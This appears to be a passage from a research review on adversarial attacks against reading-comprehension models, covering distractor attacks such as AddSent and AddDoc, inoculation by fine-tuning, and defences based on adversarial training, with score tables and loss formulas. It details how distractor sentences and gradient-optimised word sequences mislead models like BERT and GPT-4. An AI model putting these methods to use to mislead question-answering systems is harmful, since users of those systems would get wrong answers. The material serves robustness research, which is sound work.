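With the extra inputs, adversarial training lowered the clean score by 0.1 points instead of 1.2. Wang and Bansal conclude that the inputs make a model more robust only in combination with adversarial training, because ordinary questions contain too few misleading sentences to teach the model how to use the inputs. The AddSent scores don't support this, since the inputs raised them by 2.2 points after ordinary training and 2.0 after adversarial training. The inputs helped more with adversarial training only on the clean score.

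The inputs also suit this attack unusually well, because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet too. An attack with antonyms from elsewhere would be a fairer test. Antonyms are also only one kind of change that AddSent makes. Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had misled the BiDAF ensemble and found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33, and a changed number or date in 17. Some distractors contained more than one kind of change.

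Wang and Bansal examined the roughly 138 errors that their best model still made on AddSent. The model also got 88 of these questions wrong without a distractor. In 46 cases it chose words from the distractor, but most of these distractors either contained a changed name, which the extra inputs do not address, or were malformed and answered the question. Most of the errors were therefore not failures to resist the attack.

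### Protection beyond AddSent

All four attacked test sets are versions of AddSent. They differ only in where the distractor goes and which fake answer it contains, the two features that AddSentDiverse varies in training. A model might do well on all four by rejecting any sentence that nearly repeats the question but has a different name or adjective. That strategy might not help with a reworded question.

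In their introduction, Wang and Bansal describe the method as generalisable to similar attacks that insert text. In their conclusion they only hope that it is, and they did not test it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, 2020) and Maharana and Bansal later tested other attacks, and found large gains on some and little or no gain on the rest.

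Random placement also helped with harder questions. *HotpotQA* is a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) tested models on it with four fake documents inserted at random. A basic model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Training on the same kind of attack raised it to 37.65, recovering 70% of the loss. A model designed to reason in two steps recovered 46%. Versions of both models that were also trained to mark the sentences supporting the answer recovered all of their lost accuracy. This training may have made the fake documents easier to dismiss. These results are again for the attack used in training.

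Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tried a wider range of distractors. They supplemented 1,779 AddSent items with 715 items that used four other kinds of distractor: hedged claims, wrong names, denials and misleading numbers. For example, when the correct date was 1889, an added sentence might be "Some sources cite 1887 as an alternative figure."

In a mixture with about 80% ordinary questions, the additional distractors lowered ELECTRA-small's exact-match score on AddSent from 66.57 to 63.48, and ELECTRA-base's from 88.43 to 86.12. AddSentDiverse had a similar effect on AddSent, but Wang and Bansal showed that it raised scores on other variants. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested no other attack, so it's unknown whether their distractors helped against others. Their scores also need some caution because the training data included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, the same number as the development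 set used for testing, so the two may overlap.

### More distractors in each passage

In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) varied the number of distractors instead. Marcus wrote sample distractors by hand and used them to prompt GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to generate five for each SQuAD question. For "What are the Siouan-speaking tribes?", the handwritten samples included "The Iroquoian-speaking tribes are Cherokee" and "The Nahuatl-speaking tribes are Aztec". Marcus then removed questions for which the output had the wrong number of sentences or contained the correct answer, leaving 64,280 training questions and 8,992 test questions.

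Marcus then trained six copies of ELECTRA-small, the first on unaltered passages only and the others on passages with one, two, three, four or five distractors, always at the end. The test passages had up to five distractors at the end or one to five at the start.

The copy trained on unaltered passages scored 83.9 F1 on clean questions but 29.3 with one distractor at the end. These are the results for the copies trained on one distractor and on four or five:

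| Test | Trained on one distractor | Trained on four or five |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 84.2 | Above 75 |
| Two to five at the end | Below 35 | Above 75 |
| One at the start | 24.1 | Below 40 |
| Two to five at the start | Below 26 | Above 70 |

Training on passages that each ended with exactly one distractor restored all the accuracy lost on the same test, but a second distractor at the end reduced the score to 34.4. With distractors at the start, this copy scored even lower than the one trained on unaltered passages. The lack of variety in its training data may explain this, since ignoring the last sentence always worked during training. In Wang and Bansal's experiment, by contrast, 80% of the training items were unaltered.

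The copies trained on four or five distractors transferred much better, and Marcus concludes that they were not simply overfitting their training data. They still scored above 75 on clean questions, so they can't have learned just to ignore a fixed number of final sentences, which would discard most of a typical unaltered passage. But all the copies trained on distractors did worse on clean questions than the one trained without them.

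Marcus could not explain why these copies did so badly with a single distractor at the start. One possibility is that they had learned to recognise distractors by their similarity to one another. All five distractors for a question restate it with different names, as the two sentences about tribes do, so a model could learn to reject sentences that repeat the same pattern. A single distractor has no similar sentence beside it, though the model might still reject one at the end, where it expects distractors, more often than one at the start. This would fit the scores, but Marcus did not test it. Testing the same copies on several distractors with very different wording would help to check it.

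Some of the measured damage may also come from unfair test items. Marcus examined 100 wrong answers from the copy trained on unaltered passages and found that 96 came from the distractor. In 29 of those 96, the distractor had kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, and the distractor said that they "are like elephants in the African savannah". This is arguably an answer, though an absurd one, and a reader would need outside knowledge to dismiss it. Marcus did not measure how well people answered such items.

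## What quick recovery shows about a model, from 2019

Marcus used more than 64,000 attacked passages to protect a model, but a few hundred can help explain why a model fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggested that if a model recovers after a little extra training, it could probably have resisted the attack all along, and the fault lay in its original training data. On SQuAD, though, the quick recovery probably came from a shortcut.

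### Three possible outcomes

The method starts with a model that has already learned from ordinary data. Researchers continue its training on a small number of attacked examples, a step known as fine-tuning, and then test it on both clean and attacked questions. Liu and colleagues compare this to inoculating a patient with a small dose of a pathogen. ("Inoculation prompting", which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced, is a different technique.) They distinguish three outcomes:

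| Outcome | Clean score | Attacked score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the clean score | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Stays the same | Stays low | The model has a weakness that exposure does not fix |
| 3 | Falls | May or may not rise | The attacked examples conflict with the ordinary ones, for example because one set contains cues that the other lacks |

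Fine-tuning on attack examples had three different results in natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence misled ESIM, a 2017 network, but fine-tuning on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap between its clean and attacked scores and left its clean score high. With misspelled words, fine-tuning changed neither score much, even for a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter. On sentences about quantities, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the clean score fell substantially.

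A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly classify 82% of the sentences about quantities. One is to answer "neutral" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", which is right about 95% of the time. They conclude that when a model recovers this easily but gets worse on clean data, the attack probably tests one narrow aspect of a skill.

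### The result on SQuAD

Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 attacked SQuAD passages recovered more than 60% of the accuracy it had lost, but its clean score fell by 7%. QANet, a 2018 network, showed a similar trend. Liu and colleagues think the models took advantage of the distractor always being the last sentence. They did not test this by moving the distractor, but Wang and Bansal's experiments with its position support the explanation.

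The drop in the clean score is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the procedure rather than from a conflict between original and attacked passages. Inoculation continues the training on attacked passages alone, so the model may lose some of what it learned earlier. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on both kinds of passage together, its clean score fell by only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues also tried four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and reported the attacked score from whichever rate made it highest. This favours recovery over preserving the clean score.

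The size of the network can matter too. When Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh mixed AddSent examples into the training data, ELECTRA-small's exact-match score on clean data fell from 78.16 to 62.85, while the larger ELECTRA-base's rose from 85.46 to 89.97. Their training and test questions may overlap, which could explain some of the rise. Even so, the AddSent examples appeared to conflict with ordinary data only for the smaller network.

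A model's clean score can fall without the model becoming worse at reading. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to RoBERTa on a task that involves reasoning about tables. Scores rose on altered examples and fell on the original tests. The researchers suspect that the model had relied on patterns in the original data that were missing from the altered examples. If so, it may have lost points on the original tests partly because it stopped using a shortcut that worked there.

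Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is uninformative when most attacked examples have the same answer, since a model can learn to give that answer every time. No single answer dominates in SQuAD, but the fixed position of the distractor creates a similar problem. They also warn that the number of examples might affect the conclusion, so they tried several amounts, up to 1,000.

### Recovery within a narrow range

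Even a model that recovers fully may have learned the particular set of attacked examples instead of the skill behind them, as Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues point out in *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019). They tested this with BERT on pairs of sentences, such as one saying that a marriage lasted more than 7 years and another saying that it lasted more than 2.

BERT initially classified about 40% of these pairs correctly. After 10,000 training examples it seemed to have learned the task, and after 100,000 its accuracy was nearly perfect. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, the initial errors came from the original training data. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same sentence templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Its accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and had apparently stopped improving. It did much better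 on numbers from the training range, so it had probably memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. The range of numbers matters here in the same way as the position of the distractor in SQuAD.

The result also depended on how the test sentences differed from the training sentences. For sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", BERT did well on verbs it had not seen in training. But it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on other complex ones.

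### Choosing the attacked examples

Chen and Tanrikulu's *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) tried to make inoculation on SQuAD less dependent on the distractor's position by choosing the training examples more carefully. They used ELECTRA-small and the AddOneSent test set, and counted distractors in 728 of its 1,787 items.

They first trained the model on the attacked set for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded its F1 on each item. They then picked the items whose F1 varied most, on the theory that a model learns most from examples it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. They went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on those items for one epoch. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on items chosen at random, and on randomly chosen items that all had distractors.

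Besides clean and attacked SQuAD, they used two further tests. One was the attacked set with the sentences of each passage shuffled, so that the distractor could be anywhere. The other was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with less structured source texts. These are the F1 scores:

| Fine-tuning examples | Clean SQuAD | Attacked | Attacked and shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 | 49.84 |
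| 700 at random | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 | 48.00 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 | 45.35 |
| 500 most variable | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 | 46.90 |

Training on the most variable items recovered 81% of the lost accuracy on the attacked set, compared with 67% for random items. On the shuffled set, the shares were about 40% and 28%. Shuffling makes a passage harder to follow, for example by separating pronouns from the names they refer to, so even a model that ignored every distractor might not recover all the lost accuracy. With random selection, the shuffled score levelled off and then declined as the number of examples grew, which is consistent with the model learning where the distractor usually was.

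Chen and Tanrikulu's figures show that their method does more damage to other scores than standard inoculation, although they say it does less. Clean F1 fell by 2.7 points with their method and 2.1 with random selection, and TriviaQA F1 fell by 2.9 points with their method and 1.8 with random selection.

The attacked scores also have a problem. The researchers drew the fine-tuning examples from the attacked set and reported the improvement on the full set, without mentioning a separate portion for testing. If they did not hold any items back, the model had trained on 28% of its test items, the ones where its answers were easiest to change. Exact match on the items without distractors rose by 3 points, although it fell by 2.8 points on SQuAD as a whole, which is some evidence that the model was tested on items it had trained on.

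The experiment included no other attack. Shuffling moves the distractor but keeps its wording and fake answer, so the results give some evidence of transfer to new positions and none of transfer to other attack families.

### Questions that need two documents

In the SQuAD experiments, a model could get the right answer by skipping a sentence. Questions that depend on two documents allow a stricter test, because the model should also have to connect facts from both. HotpotQA gives a model ten documents for each question. Two contain the necessary facts, and the other eight resemble the question.

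One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. One document says that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and another that Peter Schmeichel was voted World's Best Goalkeeper. But a model can skip the first step if only one document mentions such a vote. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 questions they sampled. They designed an attack called AddDoc to remove it:

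1. **Fake answer.** A program copies the document that contains the answer and replaces the answer with a similar one, using GloVe word vectors. "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
2. **Broken link.** The program replaces the document's title, which is usually the name that links the two documents, with a random title from the dataset. If the title of the other necessary document appears in the copy, the program replaces that too. The fake document now describes someone or something else, so the original answer is still correct.
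3. **Balanced titles.** For each fake document, the program adds a real document that mentions the fake one's new title. Every added document takes the place of one of the original distractors.

Without the last step, the new titles would appear nowhere else among the documents, and a model might learn to reject any document with an isolated title. Jiang and Bansal found no sign that their models did this, since models trained without the balancing step did equally well on balanced tests. The researchers kept the step anyway, in case later models learned the shortcut.

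In a manual check of 50 attacked questions, no fake answer contradicted the real one. The attack leaves comparison questions, such as whether two people are the same age, unchanged because answering them already requires both documents. Comparison questions make up 21% of the test set, so the overall score drops less than the score on the attacked questions.

### Supporting-fact labels and a second reasoning step

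Jiang and Bansal tested a one-hop model, which matches the question against the documents once, and a two-hop model, which does so twice and can focus on a different part of the question each time. They also trained a version of each with supporting-fact labels, which mark the sentences the model must find as evidence.

For adversarial training, they added 40% of the attacked training examples to the original data, with four fake documents in random positions. These are the exact-match scores:

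| Model | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 | 70% |
| One-hop with labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 | 117% |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 | 46% |
| Two-hop with labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 | 103% |

Adversarial training with the labels raised the models' clean scores and nearly closed the gap between clean and attacked questions. Training on the same attacked documents without the labels lowered the clean scores and left a gap of 4 to 5 points. The recovered shares exceed 100% because the attacked scores ended up higher than the clean scores had been before adversarial training. The labels may have helped because a model that has to identify the evidence benefits less from picking whichever answer looks right.

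The advantage of the two-hop design is less clear. Jiang and Bansal also trained the two-hop model to find the name that links the two documents, such as "Peter Schmeichel". Without this extra label, it scored 37.37 under attack after adversarial training, slightly below the one-hop model. When they instead removed the component that shifts the model's focus between parts of the question, it scored 40.32, almost the same as the full model. Most of the two-hop model's lead after adversarial training therefore came from the extra label. Before adversarial training, the design itself seems to have helped, since the two-hop model trained without the label still scored 5 points higher under attack than the one-hop model.

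The adversarially trained models were also tested on two variants of the attack. Putting the fake documents first changed scores by at most about 0.3 points, which is unsurprising because the models had trained with random placement. Doubling the number of fake documents to eight lowered the scores of the models without supporting-fact labels by about 3.5 points. With labels, the one-hop model lost 1.2 points and the two-hop model lost 2.6.

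Adversarial training made a one-hop model less likely to be misled by a fake document, but its remaining errors were of the same kind as before. Among questions the model answered correctly without the attack, its wrong answers under attack included text from a fake document in 96.3% of cases before training and 95.4% after.

Labels made an even larger difference in a later experiment with a language model. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) compared training examples that spelled out the reasoning with examples that gave only the answer. On questions without distractors, the model scored 93.83 when trained with the reasoning and 91.97 when trained with only the answer. With four distractors, the scores were 87.53 and 38.37. A third version, trained with the reasoning but without distractor examples, still scored 86.17, so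 the reasoning protected the model far more than the distractor examples did.

### When attacked questions become easier than clean ones

If a model learned to ignore distractors completely, its attacked score would rise only to its clean score. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), one model's attacked score rose well above its clean score.

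Their attack on HotpotQA adds a sentence that keeps the names in the question and changes only part of what it asks. For "What island is located 808 nmi northwest of the capital of Hawaii?", the distractor places the island of Guangzhou southwest of the capital. They retrained a basic model and DFGN, a network that follows links between names, and tested them on the same attack. These are the exact-match scores:

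| Model | Training data | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Original | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| Basic | Original, plus 25% of the attacked examples | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| Basic | Attacked only | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| DFGN | Original | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| DFGN | Original, plus 25% of the attacked examples | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| DFGN | Attacked only | 49.4 | 44.0 |

After training on the mixed data, the basic model recovered 95% of its lost accuracy, while DFGN recovered 47%. After training on attacked examples alone, the basic model scored 8 points higher with distractors than without them. Ding and colleagues warn of overfitting but do not explain why distractors would improve the score.

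The way Ding and colleagues built the distractors is a likely explanation for the quick recovery. When a question asks which of two things fits a description, the distractor always names the wrong one, so a model can learn to choose the other. For yes-or-no questions, the distractor is an affirmative sentence if the answer is yes and a negative one if the answer is no. These two types make up about 18% of the questions, so a model that went from answering half of them correctly to answering all of them correctly would gain 9 points overall. Ding and colleagues do not report the retrained models' scores by question type, so it is unclear whether this happened.

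### Resistance to AddDoc without careful reading

Later language models resisted AddDoc without training against it, but they still did not read carefully. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three open models on 2,000 AddDoc examples. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 without the attack and 54.6 with it, and the other two did not lose accuracy either.

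They then wrote fake documents that fit together. One question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One fake document says that the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and another gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. To reject this chain, a reader has to notice that the question is about home games. Llama-2-70B's F1 fell from 67.7 to 53.2 on these questions, and GPT-4 lost 14 points with four fake documents. Longformer, a smaller network that Bhuiya and colleagues had fine-tuned on HotpotQA, fell from 82.1 to 62.2.

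These models are old by 2026 standards, but researchers are still extending this kind of test. *CRiT-QA* (2026) generates a false chain for every step of a question, each departing from the correct chain at a different point. A model that has recovered on AddDoc may have learned to spot a document with no connection to the others. Testing it on false chains like these would show whether it can also reject documents that do connect.

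## Training examples generated from the model itself, 2019 to 2021

AddSentDiverse and AddDoc both depended on someone knowing how the test distractors would be made. Wang and Bansal removed two shortcuts because they had noticed them, but any unnoticed shortcut stays in the training data. Jia and Liang had warned in 2017 that adversarial training would not really improve a model unless developers took more care to keep the model from overfitting the adversary.

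From 2019, several groups tried training methods that did not require specifying an attack in advance. *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, by Liu and colleagues (not the group that devised inoculation), argues that there are too many types of adversarial example to write rules for them all. Instead, a program can use the model in its current state to calculate changes to the input that harm the model's performance. The simplest version changes only the numbers that represent the words. Liu and colleagues also turned the changed numbers back into text.

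### Small shifts to word vectors

Replacing one word with another is an all-or-nothing change, but a program can shift the network's vector for a word, called an embedding, by any amount, just as it can make a pixel slightly brighter. The fast gradient method from image recognition therefore works on embeddings too.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, applied it to BERT. Let $x$ be the embeddings of all the words in the question and passage, and $y$ the correct answer. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss and uses it to shift the embeddings:

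$$g = \nabla_x L(\theta; x, y), \qquad r = \varepsilon\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the original and shifted embeddings together:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; x, y) + L(\theta; x+r, y)$$

The shift follows the gradient because, for a small $r$,

$$L(\theta; x+r, y) \approx L(\theta; x, y) + g\cdot r$$

and among all shifts of the same size, $g \cdot r$ is largest when $r$ points in the same direction as $g$. Suppose the input were a single word with a vector of two numbers, and the gradient was $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. A shift of length 0.1 in that direction is $(0.06, 0.08)$, and it raises the loss by about $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

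On SQuAD, Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, so the shift was 1% of the size of the original embeddings. The method is fast enough to generate new examples against the current model at every training step.

These examples are very different from distractors, however, because the method slightly changes the vectors of words already in the passage, while AddSent leaves those words alone and adds a sentence. None of the changes the method allows can turn a clean passage into one with a distractor, so any protection against AddSent would have to transfer from training on a different kind of change.

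Embedding-level training also often improves language models' performance on clean data, whereas image classifiers can lose a good deal of accuracy on clean data when they train on perturbed images. *FreeLB* (2019), which presents a more efficient version of the method, points out this difference. Yang and colleagues mainly aimed to improve clean performance, and their training raised the clean F1 of BERT-base from 88.7 to 90.2 and that of BERT-large from 91.4 to 92.2.

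Much of the improvement seems to come from rare words, which Yang and colleagues defined as the 10,000 least frequent words in the SQuAD 2.0 training data. F1 rose from 82.4 to 84.6 on questions where these made up more than 5% of the text, and from 85.4 to 86.3 where they made up less than 1%. Rare words appear in few training passages, so their vectors may be poorly fitted, and the researchers suggest that the shifts help refine them. Better vectors for rare words would do little to help a model distinguish a distractor from an answer.

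### Two results on AddSent

Yang and colleagues' best BERT-large model showed only a small gain on AddSent. This model also used a second kind of shift, chosen to change the model's predicted probabilities as much as possible. Finding that shift does not require a correct answer, so they could apply it to unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0.

Two years later, the same group reported larger gains with a new method in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021). Standard embedding-level training gives each occurrence of a word its own shift. The new method gives all occurrences of a word in the passage one shared shift, and all its occurrences in the question another. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "An igneous rock is a rock that crystallizes from what?" Both occurrences of "rock" in the question get the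 same shift, and every "rock" in the passage gets a different shared shift. The program stores these shifts in two tables, called virtual embeddings, and discards the tables after training.

These are the F1 scores from both papers:

| Model | Training | Clean questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2019) | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large (2019) | With both kinds of shift | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
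| RoBERTa-base (2021) | Ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa-base (2021) | With standard shifts | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa-base (2021) | With virtual embeddings | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

The 2019 training recovered 8% of the accuracy lost on AddSent and 7% of that lost on AddOneSent. Virtual embeddings recovered 16% and 21%. The text of the 2021 paper gives an improvement of about 5% for standard shifts, but its table shows gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points for them and gains of about 5 points only for virtual embeddings.

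In the 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that embedding-level training is not designed to defend against examples that people construct using their knowledge of language, and that most of the gain on AddSent came from the model answering ordinary questions better. In the 2021 paper, however, they described the training as making the model more robust.

The two models had similar scores before adversarial training, so a weaker starting point does not explain the larger gains in 2021. But the networks were different, and the 2021 method took two gradient steps to find each shift instead of one. The 2021 scores are also averages over four training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation.

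One way to check the 2019 interpretation is to compare how much of its gap to a perfect 100 each score closed. In 2019, the clean score closed about 12% of its gap and the AddSent score only 6%, so there was no sign of extra robustness. With virtual embeddings, the clean score closed 9%, the AddSent score 12% and the AddOneSent score 15%. The later method therefore seems to have given some protection beyond the general improvement, but only a modest amount, since the model still scored 27.6 points lower on AddSent than on clean questions. The two results are compatible, and most of the damage remained in both cases.

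Applying the shifts earlier, while a network learns from general text, has a similar effect. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports gains of 6.4 F1 on AddSent and 5.0 on AddOneSent for BERT-base, and of 3.4 and 2.1 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. BERT-base reached 60.4 on AddSent, 20 points below the 80.4 that Liu and colleagues obtained by training the same network on AddSentDiverse.

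Even accuracy on clean questions does not always improve. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in China, Yang and colleagues raised BERT-base's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% in 2019. But Wu, Liu and colleagues found in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) that standard shifts lowered it from 65.3% to 63.0%. The size of the shifts may explain some of the difference, because Yang and colleagues chose a size specifically for RACE, while Wu and colleagues used the same limit for every task.

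Wu and colleagues think the shifts were causing errors in the final layer, which produces the answer, without much affecting the rest of the network, which represents the text. If so, training would strengthen only the final layer. When they chose shifts that also changed the representation, accuracy on RACE rose to 68.0%.

### Turning vectors into distractors

Liu and colleagues used gradients to write new text instead of altering the existing words. Their program inserted ten vectors between two sentences of a passage, adjusted them until they misled the model, and converted them into words. They then retrained the model on the resulting passages.

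The inserted vectors cannot take just any values. Each is a weighted average of the embeddings of up to 200 words. The program collects these words from several sources, including frequent words, words with embeddings close to those in the question and passage, and synonyms and antonyms from WordNet. If $v_j$ is the embedding of word $j$, the vector in position $i$ is

$$e'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\alpha_{ik})}$$

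The program adjusts only the numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ and leaves the reading model fixed. The formula on the right turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 at each position.

Two losses determine what counts as misleading. The answer loss falls as the model becomes more likely to choose a fake answer inside the inserted text. If $d_s$ and $d_e$ are the first and last positions of that fake answer, then

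$$L_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(d_s) + \log P(d_e)\big]$$

The context loss falls as the model becomes less likely to choose the correct answer, whatever it chooses instead. With $c_s$ and $c_e$ as the first and last positions of the correct answer,

$$L_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(c_s) + \log P(c_e)\big]$$

Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.8 to both the start and end positions of the correct answer, and 0.1 to both those of the fake one. Then $L_a$ is 2.30 and $L_c$ is −0.22. If the inserted vectors swap these probabilities, $L_a$ falls to 0.22 and $L_c$ to −2.30.

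A third term controls how much the inserted text resembles the question and the sentence containing the answer:

$$R_s = \lambda_q\,\mathrm{sim}(e', e_q) + \lambda_a\,\mathrm{sim}(e', e_a)$$

Here $e_q$ and $e_a$ are the embeddings of the question and the answer sentence. To measure similarity, the program adds up the vectors in each text and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sums. For every batch of examples, it sets each weight at random to 10, which penalises similarity, or −10, which rewards it. Without this term, most of the inserted texts might resemble the question, as AddSent's distractors do.

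The full procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a model that has already learned from ordinary data, and pick 5% of the training items at random.
2. For each item, insert ten random vectors and adjust their weights to minimise $L_a + 0.5\,L_c + R_s$, for at most 200 steps.
3. In each position, take the word with the largest weight. If "absent" has a weight of 0.7 and "theory" 0.2, the word is "absent".
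4. Put the ten words into the passage, keep the correct answer, and add the new item to the training data.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged data and return to the first step. Stop after five rounds, or earlier if the program finds it too hard to mislead the model.

The procedure approximates the min-max objective by finding new harmful examples in each round instead of at every training step. It keeps the examples from earlier rounds, so the model continues to train on distractors that worked against its previous versions. Five rounds add at most about 24,000 items, similar to the roughly 22,000 that AddSentDiverse adds to SQuAD.

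The resulting text is gibberish. One question asks what distinct quality of combustion was absent from phlogiston theory, an early theory of burning, and the correct answer is "Air". The program produced "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality" to attack ERNIE 2.0, a language model from Baidu, which then answered "lighter quality".

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that the answer loss mattered most. BERT-base's F1, averaged over five attacks, was 59.0 without any defence and 73.0 with the full method. It fell to 64.1 without the answer loss, 69.7 without the similarity term and 70.9 without the context loss. Rounds beyond the first four or five added little to the average gain.

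### Five test attacks

Liu and colleagues tested their method on AddSent, AddAny and three attacks of their own. All of them add text to the end of the passage:

| Attack | Added text | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | A grammatical statement based on the question, with a fake answer | 1,000 |
| AddAny | Ten words from the question and a list of common words | 1,000 |
| AddAnyExtend | Like AddAny, but with a larger vocabulary that includes words from the passage | 2,600 |
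| AddAnsCtx | The sentence containing the answer, with the answer removed | 10,000 |
| AddNegAns | The sentence containing the answer, changed to deny a fake answer | 5,000 |

AddAnsCtx can mislead a model without adding a fake answer. For the phlogiston question, the added text was "did not play a role in phlogiston theory", without "Air" at the start. BERT-base then answered "buoyancy", a word from a different sentence of the original passage. AddNegAns might add the sentence "The capital is not Velm" to a passage that gives the capital as Quill.

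These are BERT-base's F1 scores, with recovered shares in brackets:

| Test | No defence | AddSentDiverse | Liu and colleagues' method | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 (79%) | 57.2 (19%) | 81.7 (83%) |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 (91%) | 83.5 (88%) | 85.2 (92%) |
| AddAnyExtend | 52.8 | 61.2 (24%) | 70.7 (50%) | 70.0 (48%) |
| AddAnsCtx | 74.4 | 76.9 (18%) | 76.9 (18%) | 79.2 (34%) |
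| AddNegAns | 69.9 | 73.5 (19%) | 76.9 (38%) | 79.2 (50%) |

For example, these are the shares for AddSent:

$$\text{AddSentDiverse: } \frac{80.4-49.9}{88.4-49.9} \approx 79\%, \qquad \text{Liu and colleagues: } \frac{57.2-49.9}{88.4-49.9} \approx 19\%$$

Each method worked best against text like its own training examples. AddSentDiverse trains on grammatical statements that closely follow the question, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost on AddSent. Liu and colleagues' method trains on ten-word gibberish. It worked best on AddAny and AddAnyExtend, which also add gibberish, and helped far less against AddSent. The method uses the model's gradients to choose distractors instead of targeting an attack selected in advance, but the distractors still share some patterns. For example, a model may learn to reject ungrammatical text, which would not help it with a well-formed sentence about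 the wrong person.

The exception is AddSentDiverse's 91% on AddAny, which is substantial transfer because its training distractors are grammatical and AddAny's are not. This is probably because both repeat words from the question. The share drops to 24% on AddAnyExtend, which draws on a wider vocabulary. These results would fit a model that had learned to discount text that repeats the question, although Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

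They measured how similar each kind of distractor was to the question and to the sentence containing the answer. The AddSentDiverse examples overlapped most with AddSent and AddAny. Their own examples covered a wider range, which they think partly explains why their method helped on more of the tests.

Combining the two methods worked about as well as using the better one alone on AddSent, AddAny and AddAnyExtend, and better than using either alone on AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns. That second result suggests that the model learned partly different things from the two sets of examples. Clean F1 fell by only 0.6 points.

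BERT-base scored 47.8 on AddAny without any defence, far more than the models of 2017 scored on sequences built against them. This suggests that the test sequences came from searches against other models. Liu and colleagues do not report repeating the search against their retrained models. The score of 83.5 therefore shows that the model resists an existing collection of word sequences, but a new search might still find others that mislead it.

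### The same training on different networks

Liu and colleagues also tested BERT-large, ERNIE 2.0 and QANet. The first two, like BERT-base, had learned from large amounts of general text before training on SQuAD, while QANet had not. These are the F1 scores on AddSent and AddAny:

| Model | Test | No defence | AddSentDiverse | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | AddSent | 48.0 | 73.4 | 49.2 |
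| QANet | AddAny | 54.8 | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| BERT-base | AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 |
| BERT-base | AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| BERT-large | AddSent | 60.2 | 86.3 | 63.1 |
| BERT-large | AddAny | 60.4 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | AddSent | 64.8 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | AddAny | 68.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 |

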